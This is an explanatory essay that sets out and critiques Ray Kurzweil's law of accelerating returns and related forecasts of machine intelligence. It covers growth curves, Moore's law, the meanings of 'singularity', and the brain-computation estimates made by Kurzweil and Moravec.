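# The argument that accelerating technological change leads to machine intelligence

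## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Proponents of the argument from accelerating change claim that technology has improved at a rising rate for as long as people have made tools, and that the same process will produce machines more intelligent than humans, probably within the lifetime of people now alive. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known version of the argument and called the pattern of accelerating improvement the law of accelerating returns. Other writers have reached related conclusions from coal statistics, computer prices or the history of economic growth. Critics mostly accept the record of progress in computing but doubt that it reflects a general law.

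### The argument in five steps

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out his view as a list of principles with examples mixed in. Rearranged as an argument, it comes to this:

1. Technology builds on itself. People use the tools from one round of invention to make the next, as engineers now use computers to design computers, so the rate of improvement rises.
2. Any single method of solving a technical problem follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all as it nears its limit.
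3. When one method flattens, inventors turn to a different one that has further to go.
4. Because of these replacements, the computing power that a given sum of money buys keeps growing exponentially or faster, even though no single method does.
5. Enough cheap computing, with the right software, yields machine intelligence.

The argument opens with a causal claim that Kurzweil applies to biology as well as engineering. In his account, DNA provided a way to record the results of evolution's experiments, and the body plans that appeared in the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups first show up in the fossil record, made later organs such as the brain quicker to evolve. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution at a pace that genes could not match.

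The last step differs from the others because it concerns software. Kurzweil calls brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability, and he expects the missing software to come mainly from copying the brain's design. Someone could therefore agree that computing gets exponentially cheaper and still doubt that intelligence follows. Someone could also expect intelligent machines because of recent AI systems, without believing in a law that goes back to the first cells.

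### Five kinds of growth

Much of the dispute depends on the shape of a curve. People often call anything that grows fast "exponential", but five shapes need separate names. In the formulas below, x is the quantity, x₀ its starting value, t the time in years, and r the starting growth rate.

- Linear growth adds the same amount every year: x = x₀(1 + rt).
- Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in each equal period: x = x₀e^(rt). The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r.
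- Double exponential growth has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, at some rate c: x = x₀ exp[(r/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but x is finite at every date.
- Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date if its equation holds throughout. The simplest case is x = x₀/(1 − rt), which becomes infinite when t = 1/r.
- Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, approaches a ceiling K: x = K/[1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−gt)], where g is the growth rate far below the ceiling.

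In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a case in which knowledge itself would follow the logistic curve. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, he writes, each new one becomes harder to find as fewer remain. The curve a self-improving technology would follow depends on how strong the feedback is.

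The five curves look alike at first. Suppose, for example, that each starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year, that the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and that the double exponential's growth rate rises by about 5 percent a year.

| Curve | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Logistic | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.45 | 7.1 | 36 | 97 |
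| Exponential | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | 55 | 2,981 |
| Double exponential | 1.11 | 1.76 | 3.12 | 31 | 354,000 | 3.6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Hyperbolic | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite at year 10 | – | – |

After one year, the curves' values are within about 1 percent of each other. The hyperbolic curve diverges clearly from the others within the first decade, and the double exponential does so by year 20. The logistic and exponential curves are much harder to tell apart. They differ by only 4 percent at year 20, although the exponential is thirty times the logistic by year 80.

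A ceiling slows growth very little while the process is far below it. A logistic process grows at the rate g(1 − x/K), where g is its top growth rate, x its current level and K its ceiling, so it has 99 percent of its top growth rate at 1 percent of its ceiling and 90 percent at 10 percent. If the ceiling in the example is raised from 100 to 1,000, the shortfall at year 20 drops below half a percent, and measurements of technology are seldom precise enough to detect a difference that small. The observer also has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a plain exponential at 9.8 percent a year reaches the logistic value at year 20 almost exactly. A long run of data that fits an exponential well is therefore weak evidence about where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one.

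Kurzweil expects every method to hit a ceiling and a successor to take over, but replacement alone does not guarantee exponential growth. Suppose inventors find a new method every 40 years. If each has a ceiling 100 times as high as the last, the ceilings run 100, 10,000, 1,000,000, and capability doubles about every six years on average. If the ceilings run 100, 200, 300, capability grows linearly on average, even though better methods still replace worse ones as Kurzweil describes. If the ceilings rise a hundredfold each time but the wait halves, from 40 years to 20 to 10, infinitely many methods fit into 80 years and the growth is hyperbolic. The shape of the growth therefore depends on how much the ceilings rise and how long each new method takes to arrive, which can only be learned from the historical record.

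### Moore's law, price-performance and paradigms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, started with the cost of components. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest point at about 50 components per circuit. He noted that this number had roughly doubled every year, and projected about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975.

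Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth of about 65,000-fold since 1959 among its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface, and saw room for perhaps one more factor of four from it. The contribution from cleverness had followed an S-curve, and because Moore saw nothing of equal size to replace it, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the forecast also reflected newer data that included more microprocessors, which pack components less densely than memory chips do.

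The familiar figure of 18 months is a different claim about computer performance, which improves with faster transistors as well as more of them. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recounts that Moore attributed the figure to his Intel colleague Dave House.

Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the computing speed that a unit of money buys after adjustment for inflation. He usually measures it in calculations per second (cps) for $1,000. This measure reflects improvements that a transistor count misses, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. It also covers machines without transistors, so Kurzweil can put the tabulators of the 1890 United States census and the personal computers of 2001 on one chart. Moore's law can hold while price-performance stays the same, for example if a new chip has twice the transistors and twice the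 speed of the old one but sells for twice the price.

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one method of solving a technical problem, such as shrinking transistors on a chip, and "paradigm shift" to mean the replacement of one method by another. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits.

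The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but he used it differently. Kuhn's paradigm is the body of theory, model solutions and standards that a scientific community shares, and it is replaced after researchers find anomalies they cannot resolve within it. Kuhn doubted that scientists have a neutral measure for comparing the old paradigm with the new one. Kurzweil's argument depends on such a measure. He has a reasonable one for computing, since relays and transistors both perform calculations that can be counted and priced, but he has no comparable unit when he extends the word to the arrival of cells, DNA or a species that makes tools.

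### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts at least nine ways writers have used "technological singularity." Most of the confusion comes from mixing up three of them.

In mathematics, a singularity of a growth equation is the finite date at which its value becomes infinite, as the hyperbolic curve in the example does at year 10. Sandberg finds that few people, if any, think progress could become infinite. He also complains that the word "singularity" has encouraged readers to dismiss the subject as unphysical. An infinity in a model usually means that the model stops applying near that date, because a factor it leaves out becomes more important. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and it remains a good theory within its range.

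Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in part to mean a horizon of prediction, beyond which people today cannot foresee what happens because minds greater than ours direct events. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the image to black holes, whose event horizon hides everything inside from outside observers. Such a horizon doesn't require any particular rate of growth, since a superhuman mind that appeared after a century of slow progress would also produce one.

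Kurzweil mainly uses "singularity" to mean a period of very rapid change. He describes the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but says that growth rates stay finite and thinks that people can already make meaningful statements about life afterwards. The most useful definition for his argument is a predicted period in which change driven by greater-than-human intelligence is too fast for unaided people to follow. This definition does not require a mathematical singularity, so objections to infinite growth do not apply to it.

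The term "vertical phase" is still a problem, because an exponential curve has no such phase. It is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and on an ordinary plot every point looks steep from an earlier date and flat from a later one. A double exponential bends upward even on a logarithmic plot, but it has no special date either. Kurzweil's singularity gets its date from how fast humans can absorb change and from his estimate of when machines will surpass them. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that growth will only appear to explode from the perspective of present-day humans.

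### The line of descent

The American historian Henry Adams had put numbers to the idea by 1904, in the chapter Standard Ebooks publishes as *A Law of Acceleration*. He reckoned that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power by the end of the period. He tested the ratio on steamships by starting with an ocean liner's 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he thought accurate enough for his purposes. For the eighteenth century he supposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, so his series grows faster than a single exponential, though he admitted that his statistics were inadequate before 1820. He expected an American of the year 2000 to control unlimited power. He also allowed that the human mind must reach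 its limits of growth if it behaved like a vegetable, so he had stated both the forecast and the S-curve objection to it nearly a century before Kurzweil's essay.

The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for his friend, recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The essay spends one sentence on the idea and gives no argument. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because these activities include designing machines, it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would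 follow. Good's reasoning starts from such a machine and doesn't depend on any earlier acceleration. Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975 provided a measurable trend. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended it back to machines older than the chip and forward to the computing power of the brain, while Vinge spread the term "singularity" through a novel in 1986 and a symposium paper in 1993. Kurzweil combined these ideas, treating Moore's law as the latest in a series of computing methods, and computing as one branch of an evolutionary process that had been speeding up since life began.

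## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil first stated the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he wrote that the interval between important events shrinks as order grows exponentially. In the 2001 essay he turned this into a claim about evolutionary processes in general, and he has reworded it several times since. He explains some premises better in one version than in another, so the strongest case for the law draws on all of them.

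### Feedback, order and resources

The central premise is positive feedback, in which each generation of technology helps people build the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they designed new computers at workstations that worked out many of the details, and automated factories built them. Kurzweil adds that inventors try to improve things by multiples. A method that makes chips 20 percent faster adds more speed to a fast chip than to a slow one, so a steady supply of such ideas is enough for exponential growth.

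Money provides another feedback loop, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In the second chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil names competition between firms as the main force behind the trend and compares it to survival in biology. In his account, the trend results from tens of thousands of separate projects, each with its own commercial justification. He thinks this feedback loop makes the growth rate itself grow, so that progress is double exponential.

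According to Kurzweil, the feedback increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds information but no order. A theory that unites several older ones can be simpler and still have more order, because it serves its purpose better. The purpose is survival in biology and profit for a program that trades shares. Kurzweil also answers the objection that increasing order would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. He replies that evolution takes place in an open system, where it draws new variations from the disorder around it and keeps the ones that work.

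Kurzweil's definition of order is reasonable, but it has no unit, and a claim of exponential growth needs one. An investor could measure the order of a trading program in dollars, but nobody can say how many times better a mouse fits the purpose of survival than a bacterium does, and bacteria survive very well. Kurzweil avoids this problem by tracking the "returns" of a process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness. He can measure those for computers, but for biology he relies mostly on the dates of major events, which are weaker evidence because someone has to choose the events.

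### Linear and exponential forecasts

Kurzweil thinks people find his conclusions hard to believe because they assume change will continue at today's pace. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps rising. He explains the linear view's popularity by noting that any exponential curve looks straight over a short stretch. People remember recent years best, so even experts who have watched the pace rise during their careers tend to project the current pace forward.

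Kurzweil's best example is the Human Genome Project. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so a plan to finish in fifteen years looked hopeless to them. Going from one ten-thousandth to the whole takes 13 or 14 doublings, a little less than one a year. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) added that the critics felt vindicated halfway through, when the project had finished only 1 percent, although it then needed just seven more doublings to finish.

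Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to self-replicating nanotechnology, where it is much less secure. A Nobel laureate on a panel with him had dismissed worries about the technology, saying nobody would build it for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected that much progress within 25 years because he thought the rate was doubling every decade. Genome researchers could count the bases they had sequenced and see how fast the count was doubling, but nobody had a comparable count for nanotechnology. Kurzweil instead divided an expert's guess about the remaining work by a general rate of progress, so his forecast is only as good as his evidence that such a rate exists.

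Kurzweil also describes the opposite mistake. Investors in the internet boom of 1997 to 2000 were right that internet use was growing exponentially, but they bid up shares far beyond what even that growth could justify. He compares them to the investors who financed a frenzy of railway building in the 1830s.

### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil argues that growth continues even though every individual method runs out, because people invest in alternatives as a method matures, and that the next method usually already works in some niche by the time the old one reaches its limit. He calls the resulting pattern a cascade of S-curves. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to make computers cheaper and faster, until they could not make a tube any smaller and still hold the vacuum. By around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

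Kurzweil's main example is the sequence of five computing paradigms from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. He illustrates the middle three with a relay machine that broke codes in the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor-based computers used in the first space launches.

Kurzweil plotted 49 machines by their speed per $1,000 on a logarithmic scale and found that the points curved upward. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The yearly doubling fits his reading of Moore's law, in which a chip's transistor count and speed both double every two years. Its power therefore quadruples in two years, which is the same as doubling every year.

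Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, and he promised in the 1999 book that a new technology would take over "without missing a beat". He considered this sixth paradigm obvious. The brain packs its circuits in three dimensions, while chips are flat, so engineers would start to build upward. He estimated that each connection in the brain performs only about 200 calculations a second, but that the brain makes up for this by running an enormous number of them at once. He was most enthusiastic about carbon nanotube circuits, which researchers already had working in laboratories, and he estimated that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. His other candidates included three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing. By 2004 he was calling the next paradigm three-dimensional molecular computing.

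By Kurzweil's count, computing has changed paradigm at least four times, so it is sensible to take another change seriously. Four is a small sample, though, and all four cases come from a single field in which replacement did happen. His point about niches is more useful because it gives an observer something to look for before the old method fails. But a device can work in a niche and never leave it. In the 1950s, Japanese engineers built working computers from parametrons, a kind of magnetic component, and transistors displaced those too. Pressure to find a successor explains why people search for one, but it doesn't guarantee that physics allows one that can improve much further than the old method, or that it will be ready on time.

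### The objection from finite resources

Critics often reply that exponential growth always exhausts some resource. Kurzweil raises this objection himself, using the example of rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until they run short of food and space. He answers that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded", and he names two. One is the order that the process has already built up, since each stage leaves better tools for the next. The other is variety, which comes from mutation and changing environments in biology and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but in his models computing does not come near that limit this century. He expects the limit to matter within a couple of centuries.

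This is a good answer to the rabbit comparison, because engineers can apply a design rule without leaving less of it for others, whereas rabbits use up grass. But Kurzweil's list leaves out things that research laboratories do run short of, such as skilled people, factories and money. Omitting money is odd, because his second feedback loop depends on spending that keeps rising, and nobody can spend more on computing than the whole economy produces.

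Kurzweil has a partial reply in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book. He argues that better technology makes the economy grow exponentially too, and that recessions are only a weak cycle on top of this trend. A growing economy could support growing budgets for computing. But once computing's share of the economy reached its limit, spending on it could grow no faster than the economy.

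### A model of knowledge and computing power

Kurzweil also expresses the law in equations. He calls computing power per unit of cost V, knowledge of how to design and build computers W, and time t. The simplest version of the model has two assumptions, in which c₁ and c₂ are constants:

- V = c₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = c₂V, so people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power.

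Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, and the solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. V is proportional to W, so computing power also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/(c₁c₂).

A constant doubling time did not match Kurzweil's data, in which the doubling time fell from three years to one. He therefore added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). People now gain knowledge in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

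dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is no longer constant. It equals c₁c₂N, so it rises in step with spending. Adding up this rising rate from time 0 to time t gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

which is double exponential growth, with a starting growth rate of c₁c₂c₃ that itself grows at the rate c₄.

Kurzweil published two different solutions to this equation, and only the later one is correct. In the 2001 essay, he gives computing power as a constant raised to a multiple of t, with the result raised to a multiple of t again. He calls this a double exponential, but powers of powers multiply, so the curve has the form V = Ae^(bt²), whose exponent is quadratic in time rather than exponential. Its derivative is 2bt times V, so its growth rate starts at zero and rises linearly, but in the model the growth rate rises exponentially. The formula would be right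 if spending grew from zero by the same amount every year.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he gives W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. The derivative of the exponent is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which is the growth rate the equation requires, so this solution is a true double exponential. It lacks the −1 in the version above, which only means that W₀ is no longer the amount of knowledge at time 0. The 2001 mistake has little effect on his forecasts, because he drew his curve of computing power from a separate formula, also a double exponential, that he had fitted to the data.

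The second level of growth comes entirely from the assumption that spending, N, grows exponentially. If N stays constant, the model goes back to an ordinary exponential, because the feedback between knowledge and computing power never makes the growth rate rise.

That assumption also differs from Kurzweil's verbal explanation, in which people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective. This would make N depend on V, but in the equations N depends only on the date. If spending rose in proportion to V, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considers equations of this kind in the appendix and rejects them, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because his data look double exponential. He therefore gets a double exponential only by replacing his second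 feedback loop with a steady rise in spending.

Kurzweil sometimes supports the second level of growth by observing that chips double in power every year for the same cost while the number of chips made also grows exponentially. This shows that the world's total computing power grows faster than the power of one chip. But the product of two exponentials is still an ordinary exponential, with a shorter but constant doubling time. For growth to be double exponential, the extra spending on chips must make each chip improve faster.

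Kurzweil's own figures allow a rough check of his model, in which the growth rate is proportional to spending. When the doubling time fell from three years to one, the growth rate tripled, so spending should have tripled as well. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, so the model implies more than $300 billion a year in the 1920s and 1930s, when customers were buying punched-card tabulators and desk calculators. Real spending must have risen far more than threefold. Either extra money speeds up progress much less than the model assumes, or the growth rate rose for other reasons.

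The basic loop is also hard to reconcile with the early data. If engineers designed the first computers on paper, as Kurzweil says, then computing power contributed little to knowledge of computer design before the middle of the century. Yet by his account price-performance had already been growing exponentially for decades. Something other than computers must have driven that early growth, perhaps general progress in electrical engineering. The loop may still be important today, but the long historical curve isn't evidence for it in the way he intends.

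Kurzweil presents the model as a first approximation and considers it conservative. He argues that independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better type of circuit and a better processor design each improve computing power by some factor, so V should rise faster than in proportion to W. This would be persuasive if the supply of innovations stayed constant, but they might also get harder to find. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, because W has no measure apart from the computing power it is supposed to explain.

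Kurzweil also derives the double exponential without using spending. He assumes that knowledge has a network effect, as the internet does, where each user benefits from the presence of others. He estimates the value of a network with n members at n log n, and by analogy writes dW/dt = W + W ln W. He gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), but the derivative of that is W ln W, without the first term. The correct solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting point. This is still a double exponential, so the error does not affect his conclusion. The larger weakness is that he gives little reason to think knowledge behaves like such a network. He introduces the W ln W term because it appears to match the trend, so the equation cannot also explain the trend.

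### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He gets this figure by assuming that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The rate is then 2 times the 2000 rate at the end of the first decade, 4 times at the end of the second, and 1,024 times at the end of the tenth. If each decade counts at its closing rate, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

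Kurzweil counts each decade at its closing rate, which overstates the total because the rate reaches 2 only at the end of the first decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) over a hundred years, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half of Kurzweil's figure.

| How each decade counts | Progress in 1900–2000 (years) | Progress in 2000–2100 (years) | Time from 2000 to make a century of progress |
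|---|---|---|---|
| At its opening rate | 10 | 10,230 | 34 years |
| With a continuously rising rate | 14 | 14,800 | 30 years |
| At its closing rate | 20 | 20,460 | 25 years |

Kurzweil's other figures suggest that he used closing rates. He says that a century of progress will take 25 years, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he puts the twentieth century at about 20 years of progress (the 2001 essay has 25). He describes the total only as "on the order of" 20,000 years, so the difference between 14,800 and 20,460 is within the precision he claims. His statement that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last one does not depend on the method, because ten doublings make a factor of 1,024 either way.

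The total is far more sensitive to how long the doubling lasts. Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s. If the rate doubled every decade until 2050 and then stayed level, the century would contain a little over 2,000 years of progress, about a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. That would still be an extraordinary amount of change, but most of his figure depends on the doubling continuing through decades that nobody can yet observe.

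A year of progress is also hard to define. Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by how quickly one paradigm replaces another, and part of his evidence is how long new products take to reach a mass market. In the 2007 talk, he said that the telephone took 50 years to reach a quarter of the American population and the mobile phone only seven. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and commercial mobile service began in the United States in 1983, so adoption became about seven times faster over 107 years, doubling in speed roughly every 38 years. If the speed had doubled every decade, the mobile phone would have reached a quarter of the population in 11 days.

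Adoption is an imperfect measure of technical progress, since it also depends on incomes and on how fast companies can build networks. But Kurzweil offers it as evidence of acceleration, and it does show some. If the rate of progress doubled every 38 years, the twenty-first century would contain just under 300 years of progress. The example therefore supports his claim that progress is accelerating, but the acceleration it shows is far smaller than he claims.

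### How the claim had changed by 2024

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the basic mechanism, in which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. He says the trend began long before the transistor, and he expects other technologies to continue it after transistors reach their physical limits. He again divides the growth of intelligence into six stages, starting with physics and chemistry. He also says the world entered the steep part of the exponential curve in the early 2020s. In the 2007 talk, he granted that an exponential has no such part, but argued that doubling a hundred million internet nodes affects more people than doubling a thousand.

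Kurzweil now states the law more narrowly. In 2001 it covered every evolutionary process, and rising order was part of the definition. In the introduction to the new book, he says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps people design the next. This claim is much easier to test, because people can look up prices and performance.

This restatement omits the claim of double exponential growth. As late as 2012, in *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil wrote that the price-performance of computing had followed a perfectly smooth, doubly exponential curve for 110 years. In the 2024 introduction, he describes long-term exponential growth that makes a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart. A double exponential would bend upward on such a chart, as his points did in 2001. The new chart starts in 1939 because he wanted to compare only programmable computers.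 This excludes much of the early period in which he had found a three-year doubling time, so part of the change may come from the choice of machines.

The growth rate Kurzweil reports has also changed. In 2001 and 2005 he said that price-performance was doubling every year, and a double exponential would have shortened the doubling time further. He now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. This agrees with his statement that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, which is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years. Yearly doubling would have produced a gain of about 262,000 times. He puts the gain since 1959 at 1.6 trillion times, or one doubling every 19 months on average, so growth since 2005 has been somewhat faster than the long-run average but much slower than he had claimed.

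Kurzweil still expects the singularity around 2045. From 2023 to 2045, a doubling every sixteen months would multiply price-performance by about 90,000. A doubling every year would multiply it by about 4 million, and double-exponential growth would multiply it by even more.

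## The predicted path from brains to machines

To predict when machine intelligence will arrive from a trend in the price of computing, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing a brain does and explain where the software will come from. Kurzweil does both, and he places his forecast within a history of the universe in which information has already moved to a new medium several times.

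### The six epochs

Kurzweil divides that history into six epochs, according to what holds the information:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. Carbon is especially useful because it can bond in four directions.
2. **Biology.** DNA keeps a record of the designs that survived.
3. **Brains.** Animals store and process information in patterns of nerve cells, and humans eventually build mental models of the world.
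4. **Technology.** People put information into the design of hardware and software.
5. **Merger.** Human intelligence combines with technology, which begins the singularity.
6. **The universe "wakes up".** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computing.

Kurzweil calls the link between epochs "indirection," meaning that each epoch uses the previous epoch's way of processing information to create the next. Evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and brains that could reason then produced technology with the help of hands with thumbs.

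Change can also speed up when designs are tested in thought before they are made. Natural selection has to try out each design on living animals, while a person can imagine a bad tool and decide not to make it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, estimates that this lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He expects a similar jump when machines can run these imagined tests much faster.

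The idea fits brains and technology well but fits the first epoch poorly, because atoms do not test designs and keep the better ones. The last two epochs are predictions, so the pattern rests on only three past transitions. Those transitions also left the older medium in place, since brains still need DNA and technology still needs people. The pattern therefore does not clearly show what would happen to human brains after a fifth epoch began.

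### Kurzweil's estimate of the brain

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by counting its connections:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

He then looks up this figure on the curve he had fitted to twentieth-century computers:

log₁₀(cps per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve gives about 2.5 billion cps for $1,000 in 2000 and 2 × 10¹⁶ cps in 2023. Kurzweil uses the same curve to predict that one brain's worth of computing will cost a cent in 2037, and that the computing power of 10 billion brains, his round number for the human race, will cost $1,000 in 2049 and a cent in 2059. The later dates are close together because the doubling time on this curve falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2049.

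In the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimates that simulating what each brain region does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), while a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's mind would take 10¹⁹ cps. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a much higher threshold. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the power of all human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each. He chose that factor because it seemed large enough to transform human life. If he had chosen the year in which a trillion dollars of new computers would match all human brains, his 2001 curve would have given a date around 2026. The 2045 date therefore depends on both the trend and his judgement of how much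 machine intelligence would be enough to transform human life.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec asked how much computing a program would need to do the brain's work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because scientists understood its circuits and robot vision programs already did similar work. His calculation has three steps:

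- The retina checks about a million points for edges or motion ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

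Moravec's estimate is a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's 2001 figure. It leaves about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Kurzweil accepts that such savings are possible, and reports in the 2001 essay that efficient simulations of the brain's hearing system need about 1,000 times less computing than the neurons could theoretically perform. If the same saving applied to the whole brain, his estimate would fall to 2 × 10¹³ cps, somewhat below Moravec's.

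The weakest step is extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. With the rounded counts in his 1998 paper, 10⁸ neurons in the retina and 10¹¹ in the brain, scaling by neurons would give only 10¹². The choice between neurons and volume can therefore change the answer a hundredfold. Neither method shows that the rest of the brain does the same amount of computing per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina.

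Moravec uses chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but he has no independent measure of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed only a hundredth of the power, an efficiency of one part in 3,000 would have sounded just as plausible.

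Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass the necessary 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one human when millions of people were available. He therefore based his prediction on $1,000 machines, which he expected to reach that power before 2030.

### How errors in the estimate move the date

Kurzweil argues that even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the predicted date by relatively few years. This holds as long as exponential growth continues. If the brain needs k times as much computing as the forecaster thought, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ k. A tenfold underestimate delays the date by about 3.3 doubling times, and a thousandfold underestimate by about 10.

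| Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold error | Delay from a thousandfold error | Delay from a ten-billionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 16 months | 4.4 years | 13 years | 44 years |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 20 years | 66 years |

The delays are shorter on Kurzweil's 2001 curve because the doubling time keeps shrinking. A tenfold error moves the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain from 2023 to 2026, and a thousandfold error moves it to 2032.

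The growth rate affects the predicted date more than the brain estimate does. Getting from 2.5 billion cps in 2000 to 2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 23 doublings. These would finish in 2023 at one doubling a year, around 2031 at one every 16 months (the rate Kurzweil gives in his 2024 book), and in 2046 at one every two years. An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling, so a modest one can delay the date more than a thousandfold error in the brain estimate.

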